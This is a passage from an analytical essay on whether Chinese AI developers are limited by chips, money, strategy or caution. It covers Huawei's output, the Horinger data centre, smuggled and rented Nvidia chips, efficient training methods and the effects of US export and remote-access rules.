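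The largest site where chips could work together is a better guide to the size of a single training run. Cottier and Bye examined Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the computers could draw. They also worked out when each building began operating and assumed that Huawei had filled it with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

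SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has today.

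At 30% utilisation, all of Horinger's chips could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (confidence interval 0.8–3.3 × 10²⁶). A run of GPT-5's estimated size would take about a month, and one of Grok 4's about eight months. These times are optimistic because Meituan's experience suggests a lower utilisation, the chips are in separate zones of the campus, and Huawei probably serves many customers from the site.

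Some developers are building their own sites. James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had finished a one-gigawatt site for Chinese chips and switched on part of it, and that it already ran several clusters of 10,000 chips. Horinger's running chips use 170 megawatts, so a full gigawatt of similar hardware would equal about 480,000 H100-equivalents, six times as many as Horinger has. Since Cottier and Bye found no Chinese site close to that size, most of Z.ai's site probably has no chips yet. DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster, using Huawei's new Ascend 950DT, according to Gerke in *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. How soon either company can fill its site depends on chip production.

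### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The chips from both years equal about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the ratio at roughly 25 to one.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a lower estimate, which David Feith cited in testimony from June 2026. It expects Huawei to produce compute equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's much faster B300 chips. Epoch AI's figure comes to about 350,000 B300s if one B300 equals 2.5 H100s. That is two to six times as high, though some of the gap may come from how the two groups compare chips. By either estimate, Huawei's output for the year would fill at most a few sites as large as Colossus 2, and might not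 fill even one.

Memory is the main bottleneck. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, while Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to produce HBM in volume.

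To stretch its supply, Huawei made two versions of its newest chip. Half of its 2026 output is the Ascend 950PR, which has slower memory and handles the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's request. The other half, 430,000 910Cs and about 320,000 950DTs, has faster memory and is better suited to training. These 750,000 chips, which dozens of companies have to share, equal about 490,000 H100s by Epoch AI's ratings.

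This also limits DeepSeek's plan. At Horinger, each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for other equipment. If the 950DT needs a similar amount, a gigawatt would power more than 650,000 of them, twice what Huawei can make for all its customers in 2026.

If Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. Over those two years, K would grow mainly because chips accumulate and developers learn to use them better.

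### What is left after serving users and running experiments

A developer seldom uses all its chips for one run. Suppose it owns 100,000 Ascend 910Cs, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. If 50,000 serve customers and 30,000 run experiments, 20,000 remain for the main run, which cannot exceed 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies rarely publish the real proportions, and this alone could make an estimate of K wrong by a factor of several.

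There is some evidence that serving users takes up a lot of capacity. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reported that in November 2026, to save compute, DeepSeek cut off long conversations, capped daily use and restricted message length for free users of its chatbot. A company with many suitable chips idle would have had little reason to restrict its users in this way. But DeepSeek may have needed the chips for a large training run, so the limits do not show that it was unable to carry one out.

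Developers also have some choice in how they divide chips between training and inference. A developer could stop most of its experiments for three months, or turn away more free users, and use those chips for a larger training run. Its K is then higher than its usual allocation of chips suggests, and the value of the other work limits how far it will go. A developer can also free chips for training by moving its users to chips made for inference, such as the 950PR.

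### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates based on Huawei's production leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies obtain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) concludes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power that Horinger's chips use. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures.

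The mismatch does not prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average declared value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of a machine with advanced AI chips and far too much for an ordinary one. Nanos and colleagues put this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8, reports $3 billion for chips smuggled through Malaysia alone.

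If each chip costs $50,000 with its share of the server, $11 billion buys 220,000 chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 550,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's training-grade output in 2026. A developer that gathered a tenth of these chips in one place could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation, 50% more than the optimistic ceiling for 50,000 Huawei chips. It is not known whether any developer has done this.

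Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that a US agency was still mapping this legal trade, which had attracted attention after Moonshot released Kimi K3. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calls rented compute the main unknown, because cloud providers do not publish how much they supply to Chinese customers. In November 2026 the United States moved to close this route for companies based in China, but counting only the chips inside the country may still greatly underestimate the compute used in earlier training runs.

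### Why older chips can stand idle during a shortage

Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its chips abroad because it could not meet Chinese demand. Chinese data centres might still be full of unused chips, because a shortage of advanced chips does not make every older chip useful.

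Memory is one limit on model size. During training, each parameter typically takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips have to store the parameter itself, its latest correction and a record of earlier ones. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, like LongCat-2.0, therefore needs about 26 terabytes. That fits on 200 chips with 128 gigabytes each, or on 800 older chips with 32 gigabytes each. The older chips have to exchange more data, usually over slower links, so they spend more of their time waiting.

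Mixing old and new chips often doesn't help. In the usual method of training, all chips must finish a step before any can begin the next, so the slowest chips slow down the rest unless engineers give them less work. Spreading training across cities causes a similar problem, because connections between sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. A 2,000-chip centre built by a local government may therefore be of no use to a developer planning a run on 50,000 chips. It could still serve small models to local businesses, but only if it finds customers and has software that runs on its chips.

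Even modern buildings may not add training capacity. Horinger's North zone has almost the same three-storey buildings as the rest of the campus, but so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye doubt it houses powerful AI chips. Another building, in the West zone, was complete but not yet operating in September 2026. An observer who counted these buildings as spare training capacity would overestimate K, and might mistake missing equipment or a building not yet in operation for caution.

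An inspector inside a data centre could check whether its idle chips are recent, well connected and controlled by one developer, which cannot be determined from a satellite image or a national utilisation rate.

### Which runs are out of reach

The table applies the second formula to several groups of chips. The middle column assumes 30% utilisation. The right-hand column assumes 8%, which is roughly the highest utilisation Meituan could have achieved if it used whole 910C chips.

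| Chips, all used for one run of 90 days | Largest run at 30% (FLOP) | Largest run at 8% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 Ascend 910C | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 50,000 Ascend 910C | 8.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| All operating chips at Horinger | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| All 907,000 Ascend 910C sold by March 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

Colossus 2 could carry out about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilisation. No Chinese developer can come near that with Huawei's chips, since even all the 910Cs sold by March 2026 would fall short. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would take nearly three sites like Horinger at 30% utilisation, which is almost certainly beyond any single company that relies on domestic chips. The government might manage a run that size by taking over chips from many owners and moving them to one place. A company might manage it with a very large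 cluster of smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. There is no public sign of either.

Whether a Chinese developer could train a model with between about 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP depends on who controls the largest sites. Huawei could in principle use all of Horinger for one run, but this would displace its customers there. A start-up with a few clusters of 10,000 chips could not attempt a run of this size without outside help.

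Training runs of 2 to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP are the most relevant to whether developers are holding back out of caution. A developer with 50,000 domestic chips could reach the lower end of that range even at Meituan's apparent speed, and the upper end if it used the chips about as well as DeepSeek used Nvidia's. Yet LongCat-2.0 was trained with about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 1.5 × 10²⁵. Other developers may have trained larger models in 2026 without publishing the details, particularly on rented chips.

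If Chinese developers have not trained a model that large, chips alone may not explain why. The 90-day run on 50,000 chips would take 108 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 an hour, it would cost about $110 million to $220 million, not counting experiments. Alibaba could easily afford that, but a start-up might doubt that it would ever earn the money back.

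## Is efficient training a sign of necessity, strategy or caution?

More efficient training methods can produce a good model from a smaller run, which is another reason a developer might use less compute than its chips allow. A company might work on such methods because it lacks chips, because it wants cheap products or, in principle, because it is wary of very large runs. The methods look much the same in all three cases, but the company's use of the compute it saves should differ.

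### How the main methods save compute

In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters are in many small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and passes the token only to the few with the highest scores. M4, which the Shanghai start-up MiniMax released in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters but uses only 66 billion of them for each token, according to MiniMax. A model that used all 2.74 trillion for each token would need more than 40 times as much compute to train on the same data. The method doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the chips must still hold every expert.

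Lower-precision arithmetic makes training faster without reducing the number of operations. DeepSeek-V3's training used eight-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and can be processed about twice as fast. If the format is too coarse, rounding erases the small corrections that training makes to each parameter, so engineers keep the most sensitive steps at higher precision. Brookings reports that Moonshot builds the rounding into the training process, so that the finished model runs in four-bit numbers from the start.

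Attention is the step in which a model compares a token with earlier ones to determine which matter. In the standard design, it compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A sparse design first picks out the relevant passages with a score that takes little compute, then makes the full comparison only for those. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that only about 0.2% of the data in long tasks needs to enter the calculation, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax的加减法，CEO闫俊杰首谈M4背后技术经验及工程优化*, a Chinese report on his talk. That could reduce the compute for this step by a factor of up to 500. The rest of the model's work takes as much compute as before, and the saving is much smaller for short texts.

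Distillation saves compute because the new model learns from worked solutions that an existing model has already generated. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation for their results, because Chinese technical reports also describe innovations that American AI leaders recognise as genuine. Companies distil their own models too. According to 凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026), MiniMax trained 28 specialist models in different fields, then combined their skills in M4 through distillation.

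### MiniMax M4 and the shortage of memory

On December 6, Yan gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100. He said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building the model, Chi and Xu (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. A founder has reasons to say this whether or not it is true, since it excuses the model's weaknesses and encourages investors to pay for more chips. M4's design is better evidence because it shows which resource MiniMax was trying hardest to save.

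That resource was high-bandwidth memory, which also limits Huawei's chip production. As a model processes text, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a store called the key-value cache. M4's cache takes a quarter as much space per token as its predecessor's, and MiniMax moves most of it from high-bandwidth memory to solid-state drives, which are cheap but slow. To hide the delay, the system predicts which parts of the cache a layer will need and fetches them while the chip is still computing earlier layers. MiniMax gives the scarcity of high-bandwidth memory in China as one reason for the design. A company that merely wanted a less capable model could have trained a smaller one instead.

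The size of the gain is less clear. Chi and Xu report that M4's overall efficiency rose 55-fold in two months, but they do not define overall efficiency. MiniMax reports that M4 reads text about 4.5 times as fast as the previous version and writes it eight times as fast. 钛媒体's account of the talk gives a fivefold gain over the same two months for the reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successful attempts. The 55-fold figure cannot refer to pre-training (the initial training on a large body of data), because 证券时报's *直击MiniMax伙伴日* reports that M4 had finished that stage two months before its release.

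证券时报 also gives a second reason for the score of 50. Yan said that reinforcement learning had used only 20% of the company's compute, and that he planned to raise this to 50% for the next model. MiniMax's own announcement instead says that reinforcement learning used 20% as much compute as pre-training. In either case, Yan planned to improve on a mediocre score by using more compute. He also blamed the disappointing M3, M4's predecessor, on leaving language models to a single department, so chips were not the company's only problem.

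### Where the saved compute goes

Suppose new methods let a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute. If the developer is limited by chips, it will keep using all of them and get a better model. If it fears models above a certain level of capability, it will cut its largest run to a third, because a run of the old size would now produce a model above that level. A developer limited by value could do either, using less compute if its customers are satisfied or training a larger model because improvement now takes less compute.

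Shrinking training runs or unused chips would therefore be some evidence of caution, though a developer could also cut back because it had already met its customers' needs. If runs stay the same size or grow while training methods improve, that suggests any safety limit is above their current size.

Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, have published enough detail to check their training compute. The table calculates it as six operations per active parameter per token. The figures for Z.ai come from *GLM-5*, the description published with that model's weights. The figures for MiniMax-M2, a late-2025 model, come from *Open-Weights Coding Leader* and Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

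| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Z.ai) | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| MiniMax-M2 | 230 billion | 10 billion | 29.2 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Not published | 1.2 × 10²⁵, if it used as many tokens as M2 |

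Z.ai adopted sparse attention in GLM-5 and still spent about 55% more compute than on GLM-4.5. MiniMax's run grew more than sixfold if the assumption about tokens is right. This somewhat overstates the trend, because M2 was deliberately light and MiniMax's M1, from June 2025, already had about 46 billion active parameters. M4 is also below the range of 2 to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP that 50,000 domestic chips might allow, unless MiniMax trained it on more than about 50 trillion tokens. But its reinforcement learning used only 10,000 accelerators, according to MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026). If the company had no more than that for pre-training, M4 was probably close to the limit of what its chips could train.

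The reinvestment is clearer in reinforcement learning. Fortune (2025) reported that MiniMax spent just $534,700 on computing to train M1. That sum covered only the reinforcement learning, which took three weeks on 512 chips. M4's reinforcement learning took two months on the much larger cluster, or more than 50 times as many chip-hours if every chip ran throughout. MiniMax also says that its chips hit their power limits in most stages of M4's development, so it is unlikely that the company was leaving compute unused.

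Some of this compute went to having early versions of M4 help prepare data, run experiments and monitor training for later versions. A developer afraid of losing control would probably approach such work with particular care. 凤凰网 reports that it took up about 15% of all compute for post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. This is evidence against the idea that fear of self-improving AI keeps MiniMax's training small, though the company may still have taken precautions.

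Other companies have moved in the same direction. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) described a rapid shift from models with billions of parameters to models with more than a trillion. Alibaba passed a trillion in September 2025 and DeepSeek in April 2026, and Xiaomi has also passed it. However, total parameters are a poor measure of compute, because a developer can add experts that are each used for few tokens, which takes more memory but hardly any more operations per token. The trend is good evidence that these companies want more capable models, but weaker evidence that their training runs have grown in proportion.

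A developer can also use the compute it saves to train more often. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, links to a series of updates to GLM-5 that Z.ai released between April and November 2026. According to *GLM-5.3*, the third update used the same base model as its predecessor, and every gain came from post-training. An observer who looked only at pre-training would have seen no growth. Z.ai also found that the model's hacking ability rose faster than expected as post-training expanded. This did not lead Z.ai to stop training, since it went on to build a stronger model, but it may have affected decisions about release.

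### GLM-5.4 and the claim to match much larger models

That stronger model was GLM-5.4, which Z.ai announced on November 23. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says it is comparable to models with two to three trillion. A token normally passes through each layer of a model once, but in GLM-5.4 it passes through layers 27 to 54 twice, as Maier (2026) explains in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*. Each token therefore goes through 106 layers instead of 78, which increases computation per token by about a third without adding parameters.

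The loop therefore saves memory but not compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model of this size takes about 12 terabytes of memory, compared with 48 terabytes for a model with three trillion parameters. Z.ai also avoided a new pre-training run by further training the existing GLM-5 base.

Z.ai has published little to support the comparison with larger models. Maier points out that the announcement contains no benchmark scores for GLM-5.4 itself. The only controlled test used a model with 30 billion parameters, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 19% to 30% with the loop. The looped version also received about 10% more training compute, which may explain part of the improvement.

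A design that saves memory suits a company short of memory, but it can also appeal to others. Willison notes that Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, had released a looped model three days earlier. Z.ai also did not treat the loop as a substitute for size. According to 吕 (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, its managers expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the current base.

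American developers have used efficient methods in the same way. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* predicted in early 2025 that developers outside China would adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use them to build bigger models without cutting their compute budgets. Efficiency alone is therefore not a sign of restraint. It raises the return on every chip, which gives a company with ambitious plans more reason to buy chips.

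### Is the real limit money?

Chinese companies may want larger models but be unable to pay for them. Alibaba's three-year investment plan, from early 2025, averages about $17.5 billion a year. In a dialogue ChinaTalk staged at the time between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" in China's race to advanced AI, the Skeptic compared this with what American companies spent in 2024: $77.8 billion at Amazon, $75.6 billion at Microsoft and $52.6 billion at Google. The gap has since grown. By early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year, according to Brookings. That averages more than nine times Alibaba's annual figure per company.

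These totals exaggerate the role of limited budgets, because a company doesn't spend money on chips it cannot buy. A company with $5 billion for 100,000 chips at $50,000 each will spend $2 billion if suppliers can deliver only 40,000. An outsider reading its accounts might conclude that it had a small budget.

Alibaba seems to be in this position. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's AI cloud business grew 53% in the latest quarter, and that its chief executive expects growth to slow to between 30% and 45%. The company may also scale back a plan for 20 gigawatts of capacity until its own chips are ready. If each chip needed 1.5 kilowatts, as at Huawei's Horinger site, 20 gigawatts would power about 13 million chips, nearly nine times Huawei's expected output for 2026. Executives would rather blame suppliers than weak demand, but with growth at 53%, the business does not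 seem short of customers.

AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The three companies had set aside money for Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027 and are now moving part of it to Chinese alternatives. They budgeted the money before they knew what they would be able to buy. Chip supply probably limits companies of this size more than cash does, although Beijing's warnings against overinvestment in AI may also reduce their spending.

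Start-ups have less money. The Skeptic observed that Moonshot had raised $1 billion from Alibaba and Zhipu $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. Those figures are old, and MiniMax has since sold shares to the public. The final training run is also not the main expense. On the assumption used above, M4's pre-training and reinforcement learning would together take about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek achieved on Nvidia's H800, that is about 12 million chip-hours, or $12 million to $24 million at $1 to $2 an hour. Slower chips would multiply the cost, and reinforcement learning would add to it because it uses chips less efficiently than pre-training. Even so, a lack of money is more likely to limit a start-up's experiments and the number of chips it can reserve than to rule out a run of this size.

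### Is China racing to artificial general intelligence?

A rival explanation is that Chinese companies train smaller models because they and their government want something other than artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that China puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. Brookings similarly sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, wide adoption and the use of AI in cars, phones and robots. Government programmes encourage this. "AI Plus", for example, promotes AI in fields such as manufacturing, education and health care.

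ChinaTalk's Skeptic also argued that China had gained more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they were scattered across small sites that often stood partly idle. If any investor had believed that AGI was near, the Skeptic said, someone would have brought the chips together. The Believer replied that Chinese companies would build such clusters if they had the chips. ChinaTalk found the Skeptic's case stronger, above all on government policy, but said that a radical concentration of resources could change its mind.

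Chips have since become somewhat more concentrated. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on what it describes as 50,000 domestic chips, and Horinger has an estimated 105,000. These sites weaken the claim that nobody in China will pay to put so many chips in one place, though they do not prove a belief in AGI, since Huawei can fill Horinger with ordinary cloud customers. The Skeptic also counted chips without considering how many could work together on one run, and many older chips cannot.

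The founders sound interested in building AGI. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as saying that AGI is the company's destination, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin as calling it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Yan compared the road to AGI to the Long March. Founders who need investors and recruits have reason to talk this way, but Liang's words carry more weight than most because DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress at the time. Rhodium Group also notes that DeepSeek has admitted that restricted access to chips holds it back, which suggests that the company is not content with small models.

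Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reconciles much of this evidence by describing Beijing as curious about AGI but not convinced of it. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to AGI and lists general-purpose models separately, but its executive summary does not mention AGI. The ambition to build AGI comes mostly from companies and scientists. Many of them expect it to require robots that learn from the physical world, which would make China's factories an advantage and its lack of compute less important. Qian suspects that the compute shortage helped make this theory attractive, in which case strategy and necessity are not fully separate explanations.

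### Indifference to AGI is different from fear of it

If the Skeptic is right, Chinese restraint has little to do with safety. A company that considers AGI distant or useless trains small models because larger ones don't seem worth the money, and it will train larger ones when they do. A company won't fear AGI unless it believes somebody could build it, so evidence that Chinese leaders don't take AGI seriously is also evidence against the idea that they fear losing control of a very capable system. They could still worry about hacking or biological weapons without believing in AGI.

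People can pursue AGI and also fear it. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn of catastrophic risks while training some of the most capable models in the world. How enthusiastic a Chinese founder is about AGI does not show whether the founder would heed a dangerous test result.

MiniMax shows that a company's indifference to building very large models can end quickly. Qian reports that other Chinese companies saw it as a purely commercial business with no AGI ambitions. According to 钛媒体, it decided to invest in a very large model after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had shown that such models could be useful in drug development and robotics. Commercial promise is enough to explain why it attempted a much larger model, without assuming any change in its chip supply or its views on safety.

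## What happened to Chinese training when chip supply changed?

Governments have changed how many chips Chinese developers can get several times since 2022. Each change is a rough natural experiment on whether chip supply limits training. If it does, developers should delay or shrink their largest training runs when supply falls and enlarge them when it rises. A rise is the better test because, if the runs don't grow, money or caution may be limiting them instead.

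A ban on renting chips works faster than a ban on selling them, because it takes away chips that a developer is using now. A sales ban leaves developers with the chips they already own, which last for years, so K (the largest run their chips allow) stops growing but does not fall. Almost all American controls before November 2026 restricted sales.

### From the first controls to the H200

| Date | Change | Effect on chips for training | What companies did |
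|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US bars sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Small, because versions with slower links stay legal | Bought the A800 and H800 |
| October 2023 | US bars the A800 and H800 | Legal purchases of strong training chips end | Trained on stockpiles |
| December 2024 | US bars sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory | Limits Huawei's output once stockpiles run out | Bought as much as possible before the deadline |
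| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 | Mostly indirect | Rented more chips abroad |
| July 2025 | US lets H20 sales resume | Mostly indirect | Came under pressure from Beijing not to buy |
| January 2026 | US agrees to consider H200 sales case by case | Positive, but deliveries start only in August | Several large companies got about 10,000 each |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200, and the US restricts overseas rental | Negative, with a deadline in February 2027 for existing services | Moonshot cancelled a rental deal |

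The 2022 US rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling to China, so developers there could still buy chips with the arithmetic speed of an H100. A year later, the United States removed link speed from the rule's criteria, which also ended legal sales of the modified chips.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how long a stockpile can delay the effect of such a ban. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s in about two months and published it in December 2024, 14 months after the United States barred exports of the chip to China. The available estimates show no drop in Chinese training runs after 2023. Runs kept growing from a low level, which is consistent with a ban that slowed the growth of K, but also with one that had no effect.

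Comparing runs before and after October 2022 doesn't help either, because V, the largest run worth paying for, jumped just as the United States began to restrict K. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the first controls, which gave companies everywhere a reason to train larger language models.

The memory ban of December 2024 took even longer to have an effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Samsung alone sent China seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the month between the announcement and the deadline. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, more than all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. That year was therefore too early to look for the ban's effect in training runs.

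The H20 episode of 2025 is a poor test for a different reason. The chip suits inference much better than training, because Nvidia designed it to stay within the 2023 limits, with about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but large, fast memory. Losing H20s could still affect training, since developers would have to serve users with chips they might have trained on, but the interruption lasted only three months. It ended for reasons unrelated to AI training. According to Patel and colleagues, the US commerce secretary said Washington had to resume chip sales to restore the supply of Chinese rare-earth minerals.

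Developers responded by renting chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reports that operators in Singapore saw Chinese demand grow from April 2025. In May, a few weeks after closing another route to chips, the US government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would have hindered such rentals.

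The H200 matters more for training because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. The rule caps shipments to China at half of Nvidia's American sales of the same product and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

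Even so, the chips arrived slowly. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in mid-July as negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first chips in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

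At 30% utilisation, 10,000 H200s can perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice what Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. But a company that started such a run in September would finish it in December and still have post-training to do, so any model trained on these chips will probably appear in 2027.

### How the remote-access rule works

The rule of November 19, 2026 was the first to restrict renting computing power on a large scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring the limits on remote access into line with those on shipping chips. Renting had been allowed because the bureau decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that offering computing power over a network did not fall under its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access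 to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley.

The new rule works through the supply of chips. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is there, and to those from other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

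990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report, gives nearly the same figure, about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer and faster B200s.

A total of 760 H100s is tiny by the standards of frontier training. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, they can perform about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half of what DeepSeek-V3 required. A run the size of LongCat-2.0 would take them 17 months.

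If a developer rented 760 H100s at each of 20 sites to train one model, the sites would have to exchange data constantly. The rule adds together data centres that operators have networked to work as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Small independent sites would still be useful for inference and small experiments. A developer could move some of its users to them and free chips at home for training, so the rule may reduce K by less than the rented capacity it removes.

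Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies there. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the government considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high.

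Some effects came before any deadline. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Renting a B300, a Blackwell chip, then cost a little over $7 an hour. If Moonshot had spent the whole sum at that price and used all the chip time for training at 30% utilisation, it could have performed about 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Moonshot would probably have used some of the chips to serve customers, but the deal was large enough to have mattered for its next model.

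### Late models at Z.ai and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters published the most direct evidence so far that Chinese developers are slowing down. The story, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

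The rule cannot explain why Z.ai missed its November date, because a model due that month would have been nearly finished by the 19th and operators had until February to apply for licences. One of the people partly blamed the delay on measures American companies have taken against distillation. The same person said Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could delay it further, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

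Moonshot faces the same two problems. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. Such safeguards leave K unchanged but raise the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. A company that loses both distillation and rented chips therefore needs more compute when it has less, and an observer who attributed the whole delay to chips would overestimate their effect.

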